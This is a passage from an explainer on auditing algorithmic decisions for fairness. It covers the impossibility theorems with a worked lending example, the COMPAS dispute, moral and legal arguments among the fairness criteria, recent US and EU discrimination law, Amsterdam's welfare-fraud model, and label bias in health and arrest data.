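- *Balance for the positive class.* People who have the outcome must have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class.* The same must be true of people who don't have the outcome.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that the recorded facts about each person determine whether they will have the outcome.

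The proof is short enough to work through with the lender's base rates. Let *x* be the average score of people who would not repay and *y* the average score of people who would. By the balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. By calibration, the average score in each group equals its base rate. This gives one equation for each group:

0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.6

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4

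The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the score must be 0 for everyone who would not repay and 1 for everyone who would. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. The theorem applies to any method of computing the score, including one that uses group membership.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates is

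(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (TPR − FPR).

For the lender this is 0.2 × 0.6, the 12-point gap in approvals. When base rates differ, the gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, and then the lender is no better than chance at picking people who would repay. A score that is calibrated in the strict sense can't have the same average in both groups either, because its average in each group must equal that group's base rate.

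Demographic parity and predictive parity can both hold at a single threshold. A lender could approve 500 people in each group, and 320 of each 500 would repay. But it would refuse 280 people in group 1 who would repay and only 80 in group 2.

According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s also showed that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once. The paper's own theorem is about criteria that don't conflict. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria of a certain general type and still violate another criterion of that type.

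This holds even if the groups have equal base rates. But it counts every difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, even ones nobody would call unfair, such as one group applying more often on Tuesdays. An auditor can reasonably conclude that passing a list of criteria shows only that the model meets those criteria.

### When small gaps are acceptable

Few auditors would require two rates to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate versions of their three conditions can hold together only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. As the allowed gaps shrink towards zero, base rates must get closer to equal or prediction closer to perfect, but a lender can't use the theorem to determine whether a gap of five percentage points is achievable.

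Smola and Smola give an exact limit on how closely a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR in either group. The original lender has a 12-point gap in selection rates and no gap in error rates, which equals its limit of 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. The policy of approving 500 people in each group has no gap in selection rates and gaps of 10.7 points in TPR and FPR. Its limit is also 10.7 points, because TPR − FPR has fallen to 0.536. Since both policies are at their limits, the lender could reduce the sum further only by distinguishing less well between people who would repay and people who would not.

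Equalized odds and predictive parity are easier to satisfy together when an auditor tolerates some gap between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that kept the gaps in false positive rate, true positive rate and positive predictive value within a chosen tolerance. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

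They then took five real datasets, including school exams in Ukraine and loans in Taiwan, and tested 32 pairs of an outcome and a protected attribute. For each pair, they searched for a set of people that a model could select while keeping all three gaps small. Such a set existed for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 cases. They report that the gaps could be kept within five points when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

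Whether a suitable set existed depended on more than the size of the base-rate gap. In data on commuting times, base rates differed by 20.6 points across racial groups, yet suitable sets existed for a wide range of sizes. In German exam results, the gap between rural and urban students was smaller, at 18.4 points, but no suitable set existed. The commuting base rates were closer to 50%, whereas the German ones were 27% and 8.6%, a ratio of more than three to one.

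These searches used the actual outcomes to decide whom to select. They prove that fair selections exist, but a developer has to select people before knowing their outcomes and may not have the information to find a fair selection.

In the lending example, meeting a tolerance of five points would require a better model, such as one that approves 480 people who would repay and 56 who would not in group 1, and 336 and 60 in group 2. Its true-positive rates would be 80% and 84%, its false-positive rates 14% and 10%, and its PPVs 89.6% and 84.8%, so every gap would be within the tolerance. But its impact ratio would be only 0.74, lower than the original lender's.

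A lender can also pass by approving very few people. Suppose the original lender, using credit records alone, approved just 156 people in group 1, of whom 120 would repay, and 110 in group 2, of whom 80 would repay. All three gaps would be under five points, mostly because every error rate measured in this way shrinks when there are few approvals. But the lender would refuse 80% of the people in each group who would repay. Bell and colleagues found that smaller selections often made fairness easier to achieve, which they attribute to better accuracy among the people selected. An auditor should check that the gaps are not small merely because the lender approves few people.

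Others have looked for ways around the theorems. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who combined calibrated scores with equal error rates in the decisions based on them. This is possible because calibrated scores don't guarantee predictive parity. The 2026 paper shows that predictive parity and equal error rates can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. The identity still holds, so apart from its exceptions, such a rule can work only by equalising the groups' base rates. An auditor who examines past decisions has to take the base rates as they are.

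### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known clash between these criteria concerned COMPAS, the commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to get scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters matched the scores to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk", and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, including these:

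| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False-positive rate** | **44.8%** | **23.5%** |
| **False-negative rate** | **28.0%** | **47.7%** |
| **PPV** | **63.0%** | **59.1%** |

COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A false positive is a defendant who was labelled higher risk but did not reoffend, and this error harms the defendant. A false negative is a defendant who was labelled low risk but did reoffend. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk.

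Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, since defendants labelled higher risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. According to ProPublica, which reviewed the reply and stood by its findings, Northpointe also argued that the error rates ProPublica reported were of "no practical use to a practitioner". There is some logic to this, because a judge sees a defendant's score but can't know in advance whether the defendant will reoffend.

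Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. Chouldechova reports that they tested COMPAS for calibration and that it passed. Some later accounts, including Smola and Smola's, attribute the calibration argument to Northpointe.

Both sets of numbers could be right because they describe the same people as shares of different totals. The 805 Black defendants who got the higher-risk label and did not reoffend were 44.8% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37.0% of the Black defendants with the label. The 349 such white defendants were 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and 40.9% of the white defendants with the label. ProPublica compared shares of the defendants who did not reoffend, which shows a large disadvantage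 for Black defendants, while Northpointe compared shares of the defendants with the label, which shows a slight disadvantage for white defendants.

The base rates in these data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some conflict was unavoidable. Chouldechova found that the error rates differed at every threshold, including the higher one that some critics of ProPublica preferred. The identity gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in false-positive rates follows from the base rates. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and a true-positive rate of 63%. A tool with those values in both groups would have false-positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points.

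ProPublica's headline about this research, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, is too strong. The theorems show that a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates here, but its developer could have equalized the error rates and given up predictive parity.

A gap in false-positive rates can do harm even when it has an explanation. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which judges give a longer sentence to everyone labelled higher risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then the extra time multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If the label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not.

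Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data. To measure reoffending over two years, ProPublica had to drop everyone scored after April 1, 2014, because it could not follow them for that long. It dropped the later defendants who did not reoffend but kept 998 who did. Removing those 998 lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%.

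The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact. False-positive rates depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the mistake did not affect the data on that group. The false-negative rates hardly change, because the 998 extra defendants scored much like other reoffenders. But the PPV falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. This slightly weakens Northpointe's case for predictive parity, which rested on the same faulty data.

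*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses three causal inference methods and finds racial bias of 12% to 19% against Black people in ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, after controlling for the other variables. It presents this as stronger evidence than a comparison of error rates, which is true only if the dataset includes every relevant difference between the groups. The dataset consists mainly of demographic details and criminal records. The estimate also can't resolve the original dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over which rates should be equal.

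## How an auditor can choose among the criteria

Two auditors could apply different criteria to the invented lender and publish opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. One would pass the lender because it satisfies equalized odds, while the other would fail it because group 2 gets fewer loans. The theorems show that the lender can't satisfy every criterion, but they don't determine which one it should give up. An auditor has to decide that on moral, legal and practical grounds, and readers can judge the verdict only if the auditor names the chosen criterion and explains the choice.

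The available data sometimes limit the choice. If a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, its auditor can calculate selection rates and the share of borrowers who repay, but not true-positive or false-positive rates. The auditor may then have to use predictive parity, even if another criterion would be more appropriate.

### Error rates and fair treatment

Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, defends a form of error-rate balance in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that calibration and predictive parity concern belief, because they ensure that a score means the same thing in each group, while fairness usually concerns what a judge or lender does with the score. Anyone who acts on an uncertain prediction has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other. If that ratio differs between groups, the decision maker may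 be giving one group's interests less weight. COMPAS, for example, produced 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants.

Hellman treats error ratios that differ between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. The lending example supports her caution. In group 1, the lender wrongly refuses 120 people and wrongly approves 80, a ratio of 1.5. In group 2, it wrongly refuses 80 and wrongly approves 120, a ratio of 0.67. But both error rates are 20% in both groups, so the ratio of the rates is 1 in each. The numbers of errors differ only because the groups repay at different rates.

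### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a perfectly fair model can have unequal error rates. In his example, 40 people each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. A model uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions from the information available before the toss.

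Now suppose the people are split between two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their chances, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
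| True-positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The model fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Hedden thinks it is obviously fair, so he concludes that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness. The model does satisfy calibration within groups, because a score of 0.6 means the same chance of heads in either room. The example therefore leaves open whether calibration is necessary.

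*People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that the example leaves out what makes real predictions contentious. Each person's score in the rooms comes from their own coin, whereas a credit model scores an applicant by how similar people behaved. An applicant might reasonably object to this, so a criterion that isn't necessary for coins could still be necessary for people. Another possible reply, based on Hellman's distinction, is that Hedden's model only makes predictions, and the question of fair treatment arises when somebody acts on them, for example by jailing everyone predicted to get heads.

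Neither reply shows that unequal error rates are always unfair, and Hedden's example is a good reason to doubt it. But real borrowers have no labels showing an auditor their true chance of repayment. Suppose the labels in room B were illegible and the model gave everyone there a score of 0.5. Half of them would get heads, so the score would still be calibrated, although it wouldn't distinguish between them. As Corbett-Davies and Goel note, even a bank that practises redlining can have a calibrated score. An auditor who relies on calibration should also check whether the model's information is much poorer for one group.

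### How the mix of applicants affects error rates

Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. They object to error-rate criteria because error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, including among people far from the threshold.

Suppose 400 more people from group 2 apply to the lender, all with weak records, and none of them would repay. The lender refuses them all. Its false-positive rate in group 2 falls from 20% to 12%, because the 120 wrongful approvals are now divided by 1,000 applicants who would not repay instead of 600. The lender now fails equalized odds, although it treats every original applicant as before.

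Forcing the rates to match can also reduce public safety. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used the Broward County data to compare rules for detaining defendants before trial. They estimated that equalising false-positive rates between Black and white defendants would increase violent crime by 7% compared with the rule that best protected public safety.

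Enforcing a criterion can harm the group it is meant to help. In the lending example, approving 500 people in each group achieves demographic parity, but it gives loans to 60 group 2 applicants with weak records, about 51 of whom would default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how lending decisions affect later credit scores. A default lowers the borrower's score, so a lender that approves too many risky applicants in a disadvantaged group can leave the group with a lower average score than before.

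These arguments assume that the risk estimates are right. If police arrest people in one group more often for the same behaviour, an accurate prediction of arrest will exaggerate that group's offending, and decisions based on a single threshold will reflect that error.

### Demographic parity and past injustice

Equalized odds and predictive parity both assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so it appeals to people who distrust the records. In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace the disagreement to two assumptions about the world. One is that the data describe people roughly as they are. The other is that the groups are alike in whatever the decision ought to depend on, so any difference in the data comes from faulty measurement or unfair treatment. Someone who accepts the second assumption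 has good reason to want equal selection rates.

But "the records reflect injustice" can mean that the records are wrong or that they accurately record an unjust situation. If a debt collector wrongly reported defaults in group 2, the data would understate how many of its members would repay, and approving more of them could be good for everyone. If group 2 repays less often because employers discriminate against its members, the records may be accurate, and approving more applicants with weak records would then lead to more actual defaults.

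In the second case, a defender of demographic parity must also assume that this lender should bear some of the cost of an injustice it didn't cause. Many people would accept a similar assumption about a public university or a job-training scheme, where a place benefits even someone who does less well than others. The assumption is harder to defend for a loan, because a loan that can't be repaid harms the borrower as well as the lender.

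### The levelling-down objection

An organisation can satisfy almost any parity criterion by treating somebody worse. The lender could get an impact ratio of 1 by refusing 120 people in group 1 who have strong records, which would leave 440 people approved in each group. About 103 of the 120 would have repaid, and nobody in group 2 would gain anything from the refusals.

Levelling down means making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Derek Parfit made it a standard objection to the view that equality is valuable in itself. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many methods for making models fair achieve parity this way, and that some make every group worse off. For example, if a system misses more tumours in women than in men, missing more in men would close the gap but help no one.

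They propose setting a minimum standard that the model must meet for every group, which they call levelling up. A regulator might require a lender to approve at least 90% of the people in each group who would repay. This would also cost the lender money. If the invented lender had only credit records, it could reach 90% by approving a random half of all applicants with weak records, but this would add 500 loans, 400 of which would default. The lender would need better information to level up at a reasonable cost.

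The objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. An employer with ten jobs can't hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from the other, so a loss to one group doesn't show that the change was pointless. An auditor can distinguish these cases by reporting each group's rates before and after a correction, as well as the gap between the groups.

### What discrimination law asks for

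The law doesn't adopt any one of these criteria, but it rules out some ways of meeting them. For example, a lender that set a lower threshold for group 2 to equalise approval rates would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

A disparate-impact claim takes a different route. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out how such a claim proceeds in employment:

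1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker shows that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An auditor who wants to support such a claim must therefore measure selection rates, even if they think demographic parity is the wrong moral standard. The evidence at the second step concerns how well the model predicts job performance. No step requires equalized odds, so an employer can satisfy it and still lose the case.

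The first step also requires showing causation. If a company uses a model, a skills test and an interview, a gap in the final hiring figures doesn't show which of the three caused it. The auditor should measure each stage separately wherever the records allow.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Until recently, workers and borrowers had little hope of proving that a less discriminatory alternative existed, because they would have had to design one. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that machine learning has changed this. Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate but differ in their effects on groups, which is called model multiplicity. The paper concludes that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that companies should make reasonable efforts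 to find it.

"Nearly all" depends on the model having many inputs. The invented lender sees only whether a record is strong or weak, so it can approve the strong records, the weak ones, everybody or nobody. The other three rules are all less accurate than the one it uses, so it would have to collect new information about applicants to find an alternative that is at least as accurate.

Suppose it also considers whether applicants paid their rent on time, and therefore approves 25 more people in group 1, of whom 20 would repay, and 60 more in group 2, of whom 50 would repay. The impact ratio rises from 0.786 to 0.855, and the share of loans repaid rises from 80.0% to 80.2%. This looks like a less discriminatory alternative, unless the cost of collecting rent records cancels out the benefit.

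Such a claim is harder to prove for a real model. A claimant who already knows who repaid could write a rule that fits those people perfectly and closes the gap, but the rule might fail on next year's applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that formal definitions have this kind of problem when nobody can test the models on held-out data. They conclude that a definition has to include a standard of reasonableness as well as numerical criteria. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for a less discriminatory model, but describe those limits as weak.

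A claimant may have neither the company's model nor its data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) offers a way to estimate whether an alternative exists without building it. The method uses the Pareto frontier, the set of models whose disparity nobody can reduce without making their predictions worse. If the company's model falls short of the frontier, a better one is possible. The claimant trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the data, fits a curve to their results and extrapolates it to a model as large as the company's. The method measures fairness by demographic parity, so a claimant who cared about error rates would need a different curve. A court would also have to accept an extrapolation as evidence about a model that nobody has trained.

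### US federal policy since April 2025

In April 2024, federal agencies including the CFPB and the EEOC said that existing civil-rights law applied to automated systems. Their statement, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), pointed employers to EEOC guidance on how software may cause disparate impact.

The federal government reversed its position a year later, when Executive Order 14281 (April 23, 2025) made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute, so its effect depends on what each agency has done and on who else can enforce the law.

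| Area | Federal action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The Justice Department called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026, and the EEOC moved to rescind them | Workers' claims under Title VII |
| Credit | The CFPB's rule against disparate-impact claims took effect on July 21, 2026 | Claims of intentional discrimination, and state law |
| Housing, including mortgages | The housing department proposed removing its rules in January 2026 | Claims under the Fair Housing Act |
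| Programmes that receive federal money | Several departments removed their rules between December 2025 and July 2026 | Claims of intentional discrimination |

In its June 9 employment opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII much more narrowly than the EEOC has. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. It also wants workers to prove causation from the start of a case, and holds that an alternative doesn't count if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. An employer in the same position as the lender with the rent records could probably defeat the claim by disputing what the alternative would cost.

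The opinion mainly argues that liability based on statistics alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. It therefore treats disparate impact as a tool for detecting likely intentional discrimination. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting rights, but the Court has not applied that reasoning to Title VII. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend the statute or end private and state-law claims.

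Anyone looking for a less discriminatory model faces a legal problem. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Yet an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact may also be evidence of discrimination. Hellman argued that developers have more legal room than they think to use race while building a model, but an employer that acted on that argument today would run a serious risk of federal enforcement. It would be safer to record a business reason for adopting a new model, such as better predictions.

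The EEOC has already acted on part of this programme by voting in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 on the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC also said that its action would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

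In credit, the dispute is over whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes covers disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that this phrase concerns a lender's motives, and that the laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims also refer to effects. Opponents answered that the Court used the same phrase to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, and that a 1976 Senate report told courts to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the rule, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading.

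Housing law has changed less. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so plaintiffs could still bring them if HUD withdrew the rules.

The change matters most for programmes that receive federal money. Private parties have been unable to sue under those disparate-impact rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so if an agency drops its rule, nobody else can enforce it. The Justice Department removed its rule in December 2025. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department did so in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate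 impact rule* (2026). HUD has proposed the same for the programmes it funds.

Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing discrimination cases based on disparate impact. The agency says such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race. An American company that audits its model for disparate impact now has less to fear from federal agencies, but still has to consider private plaintiffs and the states.

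### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

Indirect discrimination is the EU's legal equivalent of disparate impact. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of, say, one ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. "Necessary" is a much stricter test than the one the Justice Department now proposes for American employers.

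The EU has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British employment rule. 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met its conditions, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this did not, on its face, show a considerable difference, but said a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had placed its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and at eye level elsewhere. The court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be an especially serious one, and that the practice could even be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin. The postcode lender would face the same questions about the disadvantage it causes and its reasons for using postcodes.

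Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell conclude in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that developers can't program the legal test because European judges rely too much on context. They recommend that auditors publish the statistics and let courts assess them. An auditor in the EU who reported only that the lender's ratio of 0.786 "fails" would be applying a threshold that doesn't exist there.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

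Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. Guo, Geiger and Braun described the effort in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model, called Smart Check, scored welfare applicants and flagged some of their applications for investigation. The city trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and excluded sex, nationality and age.

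The city measured bias in several ways and gave priority to the burden of wrongful investigation. Applicants who had done nothing wrong should not face investigation more often because of their background. This criterion is close to equal false-positive rates. The reason for it, which resembles Hellman's, is that an investigation is something the city does to a person, and it can be intrusive and frightening.

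The first version failed. It wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western background and those without Dutch nationality more often than others, although it received neither fact. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. In the standard form of this method, each case gets the weight

*w*(*a*, *y*) = P(*A* = *a*) P(*Y* = *y*) / P(*A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*),

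which removes any association between group and outcome. With the lender's data, a person in group 1 who repaid would count as 0.83 of a case and a person in group 2 who repaid as 1.25, so both groups would appear to repay 50% of the time. After Amsterdam's correction, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at similar rates in tests on past cases.

The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and advises the city, still opposed the project. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, an objection that no choice of fairness criterion could address.

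In 2023, the city ran the model on about 1,600 new applications over three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. One likely reason is that the training data came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. The groups were also small, so chance may have contributed. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The alderman responsible ended the project that November, after the city had spent about €500,000 on it. Caseworkers continued to choose whom to investigate.

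## Whether the audit data measure the right thing

Amsterdam's records of past cases left out anyone officials had not chosen to investigate. Even for the people they cover, an auditor's records may contain the wrong outcome or no outcome at all, and they often omit which group each person belongs to.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Every group criterion except demographic parity compares a model's output with a target label, which is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. Auditors treat this label as the truth. Suppose a debt collector wrongly lists 80 of the invented lender's 320 good borrowers in group 2 as defaulters. The auditor would calculate a true-positive rate of 75% for group 2 instead of 80%, and a false-positive rate of 29% instead of 20%, so the lender would fail equalized odds because of the debt collector's mistake.

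*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses "label bias" to mean systematic errors in measuring the outcome of interest. It often occurs because developers can't observe the outcome they care about, so they predict something easier to measure.

### Medical costs and medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

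The researchers obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

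| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who checked the scores against cost would have found them well calibrated. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

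The two checks give different results because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

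To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The study tested that replacement separately and found a smaller effect. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the model predicted total cost, 21.0% if it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. The swap relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue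 more convincingly that an audit should name who chose a model's objective and what alternatives they considered.

Cost was a plausible choice because the programme aims partly to save money and cost predictions are standard in the industry. Somebody who thinks saving money is the programme's only purpose could call the algorithm fair. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, so illness is closer to their purpose. An auditor has to settle what a decision is for before choosing a label to check it against.

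Human review did little to help. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the label helped much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

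Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, since a doctor has to diagnose them. If Black patients were also less likely to get a diagnosis, the study understated the gap.

### Arrests and crime

In their dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica and its critics used data that counted a new arrest as reoffending. But many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the chance of arrest depends partly on where police look. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study measured speeding with mobile phone data and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

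Suppose 40% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but police catch 60% of the offenders in one and 30% in the other. The rearrest rates would be 24% and 12%. A model that predicted each person's risk as their neighbourhood's rearrest rate would be perfectly calibrated against arrests, even though people in the two neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate.

Giving a model more information can make its predictions of crime worse. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch more offenders, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes and is less likely to commit another. But the same policing makes a future arrest more likely, so a model that predicts arrests would use the neighbourhood to raise the person's score when it should lower it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues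 prove that, under certain conditions, developers should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the label (here, arrest) and the true outcome (crime) have opposite signs.

An auditor can calculate how neighbourhood correlates with arrests, but not how it correlates with crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore simulated reoffending for 25,918 felony cases. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions under some assumptions about crime there but not under others, and an auditor can't test those assumptions with arrest records. They could check the health-care case more directly, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data. A model that predicted costs from patients' current health alone identified more high-need patients, and enrolled more Black patients, than one that also used past costs and demographics.

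This matters more for some crimes than for others. Police find drug dealing and speeding largely by looking for them, so those studies are weaker evidence about crimes that victims often report, such as robbery. An auditor who shows that a score predicts arrest equally well in two groups still has to argue that arrests reflect crime equally well in both.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender usually learns whether someone would repay only by lending to them. Outcomes that can be observed only after a particular decision are called selective labels, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The paper's main example is bail, where a judge can learn whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them.

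A real auditor of the invented lender could fill in only part of its table:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 480 | 320 |
| Approved, did not repay | 80 | 120 |
| Refused, would have repaid | ? | ? |
| Refused, would not have repaid | ? | ? |
| **All refused** | **440** | **560** |

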